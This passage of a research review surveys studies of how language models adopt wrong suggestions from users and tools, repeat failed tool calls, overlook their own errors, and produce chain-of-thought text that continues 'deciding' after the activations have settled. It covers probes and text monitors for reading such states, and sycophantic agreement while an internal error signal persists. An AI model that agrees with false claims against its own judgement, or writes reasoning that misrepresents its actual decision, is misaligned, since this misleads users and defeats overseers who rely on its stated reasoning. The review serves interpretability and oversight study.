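Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and a suggested answer 0.05, so the log-odds of the suggestion against its own answer are $\log(0.05/0.90) = -2.89$. It then receives a message with a tilt of 2 toward the suggestion. A Bayesian model would add 2 to the log-odds, reach −0.89 and keep its answer. A model with a prior weight of 0.4 would first shrink −2.89 to −1.16, so adding 2 would bring it to +0.84 and it would adopt the suggestion.

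Adopting a wrong suggestion can be rational. For a Bayesian, the tilt reflects how much more likely the source is to report this number if the number is right than if the rival is right. Suppose a calculator is right 90% of the time and makes this particular error in a tenth of its failures. Its tilt is then $\log(0.9/0.01) = 4.5$, which outweighs the initial log-odds of −2.89 even at full weight. The models depart from Bayes' rule by also shrinking the initial log-odds. An earlier study, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), found that models respond to true evidence much as Bayesian theory predicts but deviate from it with other kinds of evidence.

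The model's own check enters through the tilt:

$$\phi = \rho V + \text{effects of the source, the model's competence and other factors}$$

Here $V$ is the log-odds the model gives to the suggestion being valid when it judges the suggestion in isolation, and $\rho$ is recruitment. Suppose the model in the example above firmly judges the suggestion invalid, with $V = -3$. If $\rho$ is 1, the final log-odds fall from 0.84 to −2.16 and the model keeps its answer. If $\rho$ is 0.1, they fall only to 0.54, and the model adopts the suggested number even though it would reject that number if asked to judge it in isolation.

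### Measuring the prior weight

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The trials covered eight domains, from arithmetic to genetics.

To measure the prior weight, they first recorded how probable the model found several wrong numbers for the same problem, then suggested those numbers to it. If the initial view kept its full weight, a number that started one unit of log-odds higher than another would still be one unit higher after the suggestions. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, it was only 0.20 to 0.65 units higher. Across 51 combinations of model and domain, the weight ranged from 0.13 to 0.69.

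The apparent source made a large difference. On arithmetic, the model's initial view had a weight of 0.30 to 0.85 when the number came in a user's sentence, and 0.00 to 0.44 when it came back from a tool. For Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, the weight was 0.60 against users and zero against tools. Models also adopted more wrong numbers when users wrote "my calculator showed" than when they wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. The models therefore deferred more to a claimed instrument than to a person's opinion, which distinguishes this behaviour from ordinary sycophancy. Any user can make such a claim, and the model has only the user's word that a calculator was involved.

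Much of the adoption involved wrong answers that the model already favoured. Kawada and Kellis used repeated attempts at each problem to identify each model's most common wrong answer. Where such an answer stood out, it already had more support than the correct answer on 77% to 96% of problems, depending on the model, before anyone suggested it. Gemma-4-31B adopted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong numbers only 6% of the time.

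This also weakens the case for treating a weight of 1 as the ideal. The Bayesian benchmark assumes the initial probabilities are reliable, but a model whose first guess is often confidently wrong might be right to give that guess less weight. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. A suggestion that was off by one raised a model's rate of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems it almost never solved alone, but cut the rate from 76% to 22% on problems it usually solved.

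When several messages arrive in a row, the rule predicts that the model discounts its current view with each one, so after two messages the original view has a weight of $(1+a)^2$, or 0.16 if its weight after one message was 0.4. As predicted, a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and later messages had more influence than earlier ones. The main exception was exact repetition. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, eight identical tool reports moved the log-odds no further than one did.

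The formula is also approximate because it assumes that a message raises only the number it names. Neighbouring numbers moved too, and the suggested number received only 31% to 60% of the total push.

### Rejected in one trial, adopted in another

The most striking results come from logic puzzles. The model is given a list of conditions such as "x1 or not x4 or x7", where each variable is either true or false, and has to find values that satisfy all of them. Finding these values is hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the list. The puzzles had 8 to 14 variables and 16 to 84 conditions.

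When Kawada and Kellis suggested assignments that broke at least one condition, each of the twelve models adopted them in 93% to 100% of its almost 237,000 use trials. In separate trials, each model judged 2,287 of these faulty assignments and could write out its working. Qwen3-32B rejected all of them, ten other models rejected at least 90%, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. In the use trials, each model had still adopted 93% to 100% of the assignments it rejected when judging, and Qwen3-32B had adopted all of them.

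It makes sense to keep the trials separate, because if a model wrote "invalid" and then answered in the same conversation, the verdict would be part of the text it was continuing, and the experiment might only measure consistency with that text. But the trials differed in more than the question. In the use trials, the model had to give a complete assignment without writing any working. When the researchers also banned working from the checking trials and asked for a one-word verdict, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance, and most of them gave nearly the same verdict every time.

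Most of the models probably needed written working to detect that an assignment was faulty, and they had no room for it when they adopted the suggestion, so it would be misleading to say that they knew it was wrong at that moment. Comparing adoption with the one-word verdicts is fairer. Only Gemma-4-31B's one-word verdicts were clearly better than chance, with an accuracy of 68% when valid and faulty assignments count equally. It still adopted 96.6% of the faulty assignments that it had rejected in one word.

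Other features of the design favoured adoption. The prompts in the tool trials told the model to use the tool. The required format left no way to decline, and a model that can't solve a puzzle has little to offer instead. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided. The instruction to use the tool can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ministral-3B adopted 99.0% of faulty assignments from a user, compared with 99.8% from a tool. The rejection rates also need caution. The checkers that could show their working were given only faulty assignments, so a model that called everything invalid would have scored 100%.

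The separate trials show that a model's skill at checking claims is a poor guide to whether it will adopt errors. Calling this compliance would require evidence that the model's activations encoded a judgment of the claim while it was answering, which these trials don't provide.

Kawada and Kellis repeated the design with scientific problems, and the results were much more varied.

| Model and task | Right answers it accepted | Wrong answers it rejected | Rejected answers it adopted |
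|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, finding a gene-like stretch of DNA | 50% | 40% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, heat exchange between bodies | 91% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, heat exchange between bodies | 100% | 100% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, genotypes in a family tree | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, complementary DNA strand | 80% | 59% | 10.5% |

Llama-3.1-70B's 99.4% is the highest figure in the scientific domains, but it is weak evidence because the model's verdicts on that task were no better than guesses. Qwen3-14B's result is much stronger evidence, since the model judged heat-exchange answers almost perfectly but still adopted nearly all the wrong ones. Gemma-4-31B adopted 97% of faulty assignments in the logic puzzles but 18% of wrong genotypes, so the gap between judging an answer and adopting it depends heavily on the task as well as the model.

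### From the suggested number to the answer

Kawada and Kellis intervened on the activations of models doing arithmetic, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, to see how a suggestion reaches the answer. They divide the process into admission, promotion, transport and late integration.

Admission means the model treats a number as a possible answer to the current problem. When the researchers attributed the number to an unrelated problem but kept it in the same place in the sentence, Llama's rate of adopting it fell from 86% to 33%, so the number's presence in the prompt explains only part of its effect. Qwen3-8B's activations, however, raised the unrelated number more than the proposed one, so admission does not work the same way in every model.

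During promotion, the suggested number rises in the model's internal ranking of possible answers. The researchers used the logit lens to track these rankings through the layers, comparing prompts that suggested the model's favourite error with matched prompts that suggested another wrong number. The favourite error rose about nine times as far as the correct answer fell, so the suggestion worked mostly by adding support for the error rather than by reducing support for the correct answer.

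Activation patching showed at what depth this influence moves to the position where the model produces its answer. The researchers ran each problem with the favourite error as the suggestion, then patched in states from a run with a different wrong number. Before patching, the favourite error led the correct answer by about 10. Patching at the position of the suggested number, anywhere up to layer 17 of 32, reduced that margin to just over 2, as if the user had mentioned the other number. By layer 31 the same patch had almost no effect, because the information had already passed to later positions. Patching at the answer position had no effect in early layers and a large one near the end. The two effects were equal at around layer 25, or 79% of the way through the network. In Qwen3-8B they were equal at 81%.

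Even the latest patch at the answer position left the average margin at 3.4, on the side of the threshold that favors the error. Patching there changed the final answer on only 19% of problems. When the answer did change, the patch usually took effect in the last few layers, which is why the researchers call the integration late.

They also blocked attention to the suggested number in layers 20 to 28. This moved the error's log-probability about 60% of the way back to its level without any suggestion, while blocking attention to random words in the question had almost no effect. The model's own tendency towards the error remained. In five models where the suggestion had a measurable effect, blocking a similar band of layers removed 39% to 71% of that effect, although only three of the estimates were clearly different from zero. How the suggestion reaches the answer also depends on the task.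 When the answer was a longer list of numbers, blocking attention to the original suggestion removed only 2.5% of its effect in Llama, because the model could read the values from copies later in the text.

### The last-digit check in Llama and Gemma

None of these stages requires the model to check the suggestion. To find out whether a check can interrupt them, Kawada and Kellis looked for a direction in the activations that separated suggestions with the correct last digit from those with a wrong one. A probe along this direction scored 0.84 on new problems in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with about 0.47 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

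They then steered each model along its own direction. In Gemma, this moved the margin 4.3 times as far as a random direction of the same size, and 7.5 times as far when they repeated the test on new problems. In Llama, it moved the margin less than the random direction did. Stronger steering also raised Gemma's adoption rate in written answers from 37% to 53%, while Llama's hardly changed. Steering worked in 18 of Gemma's layers and in none of Llama's.

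Kawada and Kellis attribute the contrast to recruitment, meaning that both models represent whether the last digit fits, but the rest of the network uses this representation to settle the answer only in Gemma. Switching off three attention heads in Gemma's layer 35 removed about 20% of the steering effect, so these heads carry part of the connection. The models' ordinary behaviour also supports this explanation. Among wrong numbers with similar initial support, Gemma favoured those with the correct last digit and Llama did not, although one of the methods used for this comparison couldn't distinguish Gemma-4-E4B's preference from zero.

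Llama's judgement may still play some part in its answers. In another experiment, the researchers asked for a one-word verdict on suggested sums and recorded the log-odds of "correct" over "incorrect". Among numbers with equal initial support, those with a more favourable verdict gained more support from being suggested, including in Llama-3.1-8B. Each extra unit of log-odds went with an additional gain of 0.37 when the number came from a user and 0.50 when it came from a tool. This is only a correlation, and the verdict was unreliable, ranking the right answer above a wrong one just 59% of the time. But it suggests that the steering result applies to the last-digit check, not to everything Llama might use to judge a number.

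The link between steering and behaviour is also weak across models. In the six models that were steered, the size of the steering effect was unrelated to the behavioural estimate of recruitment (rank correlation −0.03). A rescaled version of the test gave a correlation of 0.40, but it had to exclude Gemma-4-31B, the model with the strongest behavioural sign of recruitment, because even small random pushes changed that model's margin unpredictably.

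### A verdict that follows the answer

Kawada and Kellis used another method, the J-lens, to separate what a model could say about a suggestion from what determines its answer. They split each hidden state into the part that can be reconstructed from up to 25 vocabulary items and the rest. On 60 problems, they replaced one part or the other with the same part from a run in which the model had not adopted the suggestion.

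| Part replaced | Suggestions adopted by Llama-3.1-8B (of 60) | Suggestions adopted by Qwen3-8B (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 25 |
| Whole state | 0 | 13 |
| Part the J-lens can put into words | 28 | 25 |
| Remainder | 0 | 15 |

Replacing the part of the activations that the J-lens can decode into words had no effect on whether either model adopted the number, though a repeat with Llama changed one answer. Yet in Llama this part decoded to words of rejection, such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead".

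In the experiments of Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, replacing *spider* with *ant* through the same lens did change the answer, so this part of the state can control behaviour in other tasks. It is also a small part of the activations, so replacing it is a mild intervention. But size alone doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the remainder's contribution with a random one of equal size, Llama still adopted 21 of the 60 suggestions, compared with none after the real swap.

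The clean split depends on the tool. When Llama's states were divided with a sparse autoencoder instead of the J-lens, replacing either part cut adoption sharply, to 7 and 4 out of 60. The content that decides the answer is therefore hard to express through the J-lens, but other methods can still find it.

Kawada and Kellis also asked Llama whether the suggested number was correct, both before and after it answered. Before answering, it called 58 of the 60 wrong numbers correct. After answering normally, it called 29 correct and 31 incorrect, close to the 28 it had adopted. When the swap had stopped it from adopting any of them, it called all 60 incorrect.

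The intervention changed Llama's answer, and its stated verdict on the number then changed to match. The earlier verdicts show that Llama had not found the mistake before answering, since it had approved almost every number, including those it went on to ignore. By the later question it had already committed to an answer, and it could reject a number that differed from that answer without checking the arithmetic. The later verdict alone could therefore wrongly suggest that Llama had checked the number and found the mistake before answering.

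### When checking changes the answer

Judging a claim wrong does sometimes make a model less likely to adopt it, and Kawada and Kellis argue that this happens most when the claim is easy to check. Their best example is the complementary DNA strand, which a model can check letter by letter. Of the five physics and biology tasks, this was the only one where a model's correct rejection measurably reduced adoption, and the reduction was small. Qwen3-32B's adoption rate was about 5 percentage points lower for wrong strands it had rejected than for wrong strands in general.

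The effort saved by checking a claim instead of solving the problem can't fully explain whether models adopt wrong claims, since checking also takes far less work than solving in the logic puzzles, where adoption was nearly total. Whether the model can finish the check without writing anything down may matter more. It may be able to compare 20 to 60 letters this way but not evaluate dozens of conditions. The genotype task fits this reading, since each condition involves only one person or a child and two parents. When Gemma-4-31B had rejected a wrong set of genotypes in a checking trial, it gave a valid set of its own in 80% of the matching use trials.

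Giving models room to reason before answering can also help, but few used it. In some of the use trials on scientific problems, models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working, but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Kawada and Kellis switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes throughout the study, so models that reason at length by default might adopt fewer errors.

Gemma-4-31B did write out its working when allowed to. In problems about currents in an electrical circuit, it adopted 93% of wrong suggestions when it had to answer at once. With working allowed, it adopted 45% in the third of trials with the shortest working, 40% in the middle third and 21% in the third with the longest. The drop from 93% is good evidence that working helps, because the researchers controlled whether the model could do any. The decline across the thirds is harder to interpret, since Gemma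 chose how much to write and may have written more on problems it could solve.

Overall, Gemma corrected the suggested currents in 317 of these trials and adopted the wrong suggestion in 196. In 54 of those 196, its working contained all the correct values it needed, but its final answer still repeated the suggestion. These cases avoid the main weakness of the logic puzzles because the correct values and the wrong answer came from the same trial.

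## Earlier answers and written reasoning that hide a change of belief

A language model processes its own earlier output as part of the conversation. An answer it has already given can therefore keep it from accepting a correction that it would have accepted before answering. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can keep comparing options in this text after its activations already encode its choice.

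### A first answer that resists correction

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested how a model's first answer affects its response to advice. Qwen3.5-27B answered four-option exam questions that it got right only some of the time, giving a short explanation with each answer. Ni then asked again, adding a note from another participant that named the correct option, sometimes with reasons. In some runs the model's first answer and explanation came before the note, either as its own previous turn or as a quotation from someone else. The table shows how many wrong first answers the model corrected.

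| What came before the note | No note | Note without reasons | Note with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| The wrong answer, as the model's own turn | 8.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| The wrong answer, quoted as someone else's | 15.7% | 44.8% | 80.0% |

When the model was shown its own wrong answer, it mostly ignored a note without reasons, but a note with reasons still fixed 71.4% of the errors. Showing the answer also made the model revise less often when it got no note. After subtracting that effect, showing the answer still made the note without reasons about 40 percentage points less effective, with a plausible range of 15 to 64. The note with reasons became 7 points less effective, which could be chance.

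The replay also protected correct answers. When the note named a wrong option without giving reasons, the model gave up 27.6% of its correct answers if nothing came before the note and 1.9% if its earlier answer came first. The quoted version worked about equally well, so most of this effect doesn't depend on the model having written the text.

Other experiments also found that models change their answers less often when their first answer is visible. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, models changed their answers in 17.2% of trials when the first answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden. Ni and Zou found that hiding an agent's earlier answer nearly doubles how often it adopts the majority's wrong answer.

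The position of the advice also matters. Ni tested false notes on questions the model otherwise almost never missed. A note without reasons led to an error rate of 10.9% in the system message, which comes before the question, and 21.7% after the answer options. A note with a persuasive argument led to the highest error rate just before the question (67.2%) and the lowest after the options (40.4%). A correction that fails in one position might therefore succeed in another.

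Ni measured only behaviour, so the results don't show what happened inside the model when a correct note failed. The note may have caused an update that the model didn't express, or the replayed answer may have kept the note from having much internal effect.

### The pull to copy a failed action

Copying could explain part of this, since a worked answer protected itself whoever it came from. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured copying in agents, which are models that act by calling tools such as a calendar or a contact search. When a call fails, the software that runs the agent usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. The error message is supposed to make the model less likely to repeat the call. Gumaan's corrective gain measures whether it does:

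$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

Here $C$ is the transcript before the attempt, $a$ is the failed call, $o$ is the error message, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes the call. A positive gain means that the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

The gain was negative in all six models tested, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office, recording the failure made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely on average. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

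To separate copying from understanding, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement $n$, which gave no sign of whether the call had worked. The change in log-probability then splits into two parts:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, n)}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o)}{\pi(a \mid C, a, n)}}_{\text{meaning of the error}}$$

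Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In the office tasks, the error message itself made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. In a second set of tasks, where models repaired Python programs, the message made a repeat slightly less likely. For SmolLM2-360M, for example, having the faulty program in the context raised that program's log-probability by 71.0, and the error message lowered it by 0.7. Someone who saw the model repeat the program might conclude that it had ignored the message, when copying had outweighed a small correct update.

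Telling the models not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Replacing the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, because the model could no longer copy the exact text. Deleting the attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, since the model was then back in the context that had produced the mistake.

Gumaan worked with output probabilities and did not examine activations. The failed calls were also edited versions of correct ones rather than the models' own mistakes. Within each model family, the larger model had a weaker tendency to repeat the call, so these results may not carry over to the far larger models now used as agents.

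### The self-correction blind spot

A model can also leave an error standing when nobody has commented on it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked models questions such as what 1 + 1 is and planted the answer 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but ends its turn without correcting itself. The self-correction blind spot measures this difference:

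$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's turn})}$$

If a model recovers from 80% of errors when they appear in the user's turn and 20% of the same errors when they appear in its own turn, its blind spot is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 75\%$. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without a separate reasoning phase. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

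Tsui concludes that the models have the knowledge to fix these errors but fail to use it. However, the two conditions differ in whether the model has to keep writing, as well as in who made the error. A model that receives an error from a user has to write a reply, while a model that has just written "The answer is 3" can stop. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that models often find the error if they keep writing.

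The tests with planted errors also overstate how many errors a model could catch in practice. When Tsui presented real model errors as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest.

Training seems to be a major cause of the blind spot. Tsui found that common datasets for training chat models contain almost no examples of self-correction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included self-correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

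Most of this evidence is behavioural, but Tsui also intervened on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui used the average difference between activations in the two conditions to find a direction that tracks whose turn the error is in. Steering the models away from "my turn" at layer 13 made them correct more of the errors in their own replies, while steering in a random direction mostly had no effect. The models' representation of whose turn contains the error therefore influences whether they correct it. The experiment doesn't show that the models had already registered the error internally.

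### A signal just after the answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for such a signal in the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They had the model answer 7,227 trivia questions, showed it each answer again, asked whether the answer was correct, and then let it answer a second time. They trained probes on the activations at the line break right after the first answer. This line break comes before the request to check, so the activations there can reflect the question and the answer but not the request.

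Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers as correct. The probe predicted whether Gemma would accept or reject a wrong answer with an AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best predictor based on the model's outputs, such as its stated confidence. When Gemma rejected an error, an internal sign of it was usually present before anyone asked about the answer. This fits the idea of an unexpressed update, with the model's own completed answer as the new information. When Gemma accepted an error, the probe had mostly predicted acceptance, so there is little reason to think that the model had detected the error internally.

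The probe was less informative about how the model then revised its answers. It predicted whether Gemma would change a wrong answer with an AUC of 0.921, but the model's outputs predicted this nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.901. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUC of only 0.614, though the outputs were no better than chance. The probe's AUC for this second prediction was 0.774 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

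An intervention showed that the signal can affect the model's verdict. The researchers corrupted the answer in the prompt until Gemma could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Erasing only the activations at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

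### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

A chain of thought gives researchers more text in which to look for a change of belief, but the text can be out of step with the activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from unfinished reasoning:

- An attention probe combines the activations from all the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each answer option.
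- Forced answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the same model choose an option immediately.
- A text monitor, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives only the written reasoning and either names an option or declines because the text doesn't yet indicate one.

They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Most MMLU-Redux questions require recalling a fact, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

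On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. On this measure, a value near 0 means the two rose at the same rate.

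| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

This is probably because a model can recall a familiar fact while it processes the question, but has to write down intermediate results to solve a problem with several steps. Difficulty also depends on the model. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, probes predicted the answers to MMLU questions less accurately at the start, which suggests that these models relied more on their reasoning. GPT-OSS still had a sizeable mismatch on GPQA, so the text can lag behind the activations even on hard questions.

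Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but its text doesn't reveal this. In one example, a question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned one option a probability above 90% from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. The probe's reading was stable throughout, so no belief changed, although the text read as if the model were still deciding.

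### Backtracking and doubt

Chains of thought often contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". These seem to be more than a habit of style, because they are less common when the probe is confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues tested this with 522 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU questions. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. The monitor flagged backtracking, sudden realisations or reconsiderations in 2.0% of the steps in those responses, compared with 4.5% in the others.

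Expressions of doubt were therefore about twice as common when the activations had not settled on an answer from the start, which suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. But a twofold difference doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that these expressions occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large probe shifts.

The timing of expressed doubt is also inconsistent. Boppana and colleagues checked whether expressions of doubt occurred within ten steps of a shift of at least 20% in the probe's reading. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but this did not hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the doubt tended to come before the shift. The results also changed substantially with the chosen window and minimum shift size. Doubt in the text is some evidence of uncertainty in the response as a whole, but it does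 not reliably show when the internal state changed.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often express doubt after their answer has stopped changing. They stopped three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Gemma 4 26B reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The remaining reasoning often included hedging and rechecking but barely affected the answer. Probes trained on the models' activations could also detect when a model had settled on its answer.

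Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than question difficulty, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*. But they excluded questions that a model answered correctly without reasoning, which probably removed many of the easy recall questions that the earlier result relied on.

The later text can still affect the answer. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs when the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in that text, but in only 72% when they altered half of them.

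### What an answer probe detects

The conclusions of *Reasoning Theater* depend on what information its attention probe uses. In that study, a simple linear probe on one token at a time performed near chance. The forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports that such probes also stayed near chance on Gemma 3 27B until the last 40 tokens of reasoning that averaged 260 tokens. The attention probe may succeed because information about the answer is spread over many positions. If so, no single position has to hold a running belief that the model updates as it writes.

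A probe might also detect the option that the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training separate probes for the next option named in the text and for the final answer. They probed Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic logic puzzles, just before it first named a wrong option. The next-option probe was right 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%.

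The pattern reversed on MMLU questions with Qwen3-8B and an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option, even before the text had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it tracked the model's choice rather than the correct one. This supports the finding that models settle early on easy questions. But the two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and Han and colleagues couldn't establish which difference reversed the result.

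Interventions provide stronger evidence that a decision can come before the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Steering the activations along the direction they had found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

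The reasoning can also stay nearly the same when the answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), a behavioural study, examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The two chains of thought were 96% as similar to each other as those in pairs with matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

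### The belief-action gap in agents

For an agent, the output to compare with the internal state is an action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small text-based maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained probes on the activations to estimate where the agent "believed" it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred how much the model valued each situation from the actions it chose. The belief-action gap is the value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action for its estimated belief:

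$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s, a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s, a)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the belief estimated by the probes, $a$ is the action taken, and $g(s, a)$ is the value of the situation that $a$ leads to from state $s$. Suppose the probes give a 90% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 10% chance that it is in another. Moving up is worth 2 in the first cell and 0 in the second, so its expected value is 1.8. Moving left is worth 1 in both. If the agent moves left, the gap is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8.

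Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning seems to have helped the model choose an action that fitted the information it already had. The improvement did not come from a more precise estimate of its position. On states not seen in training, the probes placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

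These numbers are rough, because the gap depends on the inferred values. The value model correctly predicted which of four possible actions the agent would choose only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the agent chose to walk into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately. As with Kawada and Kellis's separate checking trials, these correct reports don't prove that the agent was using the information when it acted.

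The researchers forced the model to answer at points during its reasoning and found that its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text also stated a clear commitment, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. The researchers also tracked six of the model's reports about the maze. Only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred action came with any of these reports becoming correct or incorrect.

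The written reasoning still strongly influenced the action. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given the action it would otherwise have taken a probability below 0.7. It switched in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 0.95 or higher. Steering the activations towards a chosen action worked in 3.6% of cases, no better than steering them in a random direction. Replacing the entire state of the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected the action only 20.8% of the time. These activation edits covered only a short stretch of the reasoning, so the model may have drawn on earlier, unchanged text.

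## Agreeing with a user while the error signal persists

A user who insists on something false can also create a gap between what a model represents and what it does. Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model when it gives in to a user who says that Australia's capital is Sydney. Some argue that the model registers the error but complies anyway. Others argue that the user's claim overwrites the representation of Canberra, leaving no trace of the correct answer when the model replies. A monitor that reads activations could catch the error only if some signal of it remains.

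### Attention heads that respond to false claims

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the most detailed case that models notice the error. Pandey gave twelve open-weight models from five companies prompts in which a user stated an answer to a trivia question and asked, "Am I correct?" Some of these answers were right and others wrong. In a separate task about different facts, the models judged whether plain statements were true or false. Pandey then scored every attention head $h$ by how much its output differed between wrong and right claims:

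$$w_h = \left\| W_O^{h}\left(\bar{v}_h^{\text{wrong}} - \bar{v}_h^{\text{right}}\right) \right\|$$

Here $\bar{v}_h$ is the head's average output over one kind of claim, and $W_O^h$ is the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream.

Mostly the same heads ranked highest in both tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 for users' claims were also in the top 15 for plain statements; about one would be expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. When Pandey replaced the true/false task with another that still required judging correctness, Gemma's overlap stayed at 13, but it fell to 5 when the task no longer involved correctness.

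Pandey then set the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's rate of agreeing with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on plain statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. Gemma could evidently judge plain statements without these heads, but relied on them to contradict a user.

This experiment shows that the heads help Gemma disagree, but not that they signalled an error in the 28% of cases where Gemma agreed, which is what Pandey's title requires. The head scores don't show this either, because they average over all wrong claims, including those Gemma rejected.

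Qwen3-8B is a better test, since it agreed with every wrong claim in Pandey's held-out set. Even so, 25 of its top 34 heads were common to both tasks. Pandey also trained a probe to separate the model's activations on users' wrong claims from those on right ones, and it also separated false plain statements from true ones with an AUC of 0.85. A signal related to correctness was therefore almost certainly present while the model agreed with the wrong claims.

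Social pressure may not be why Qwen3-8B agreed, though. It scored 50% on the true/false task, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer if half the statements were true. That pattern resembles the misplaced threshold that Villuri and colleagues found in a smaller Qwen model.

Silencing the shared heads raised agreement in Gemma but lowered it by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. If the heads carried only an error signal, removing them should not make a model disagree more. When Pandey switched off all of Phi-4's attention heads and restored one of the shared ones, the model agreed with 41% of wrong claims, compared with 1% when intact. The shared heads can therefore promote agreement as well as resist it, depending on the model and on what else is switched off.

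### What post-training changes

If post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) only teaches a model to disagree more often, the error signal should still be present afterward. Pandey tested this on two versions of Llama that share base weights.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
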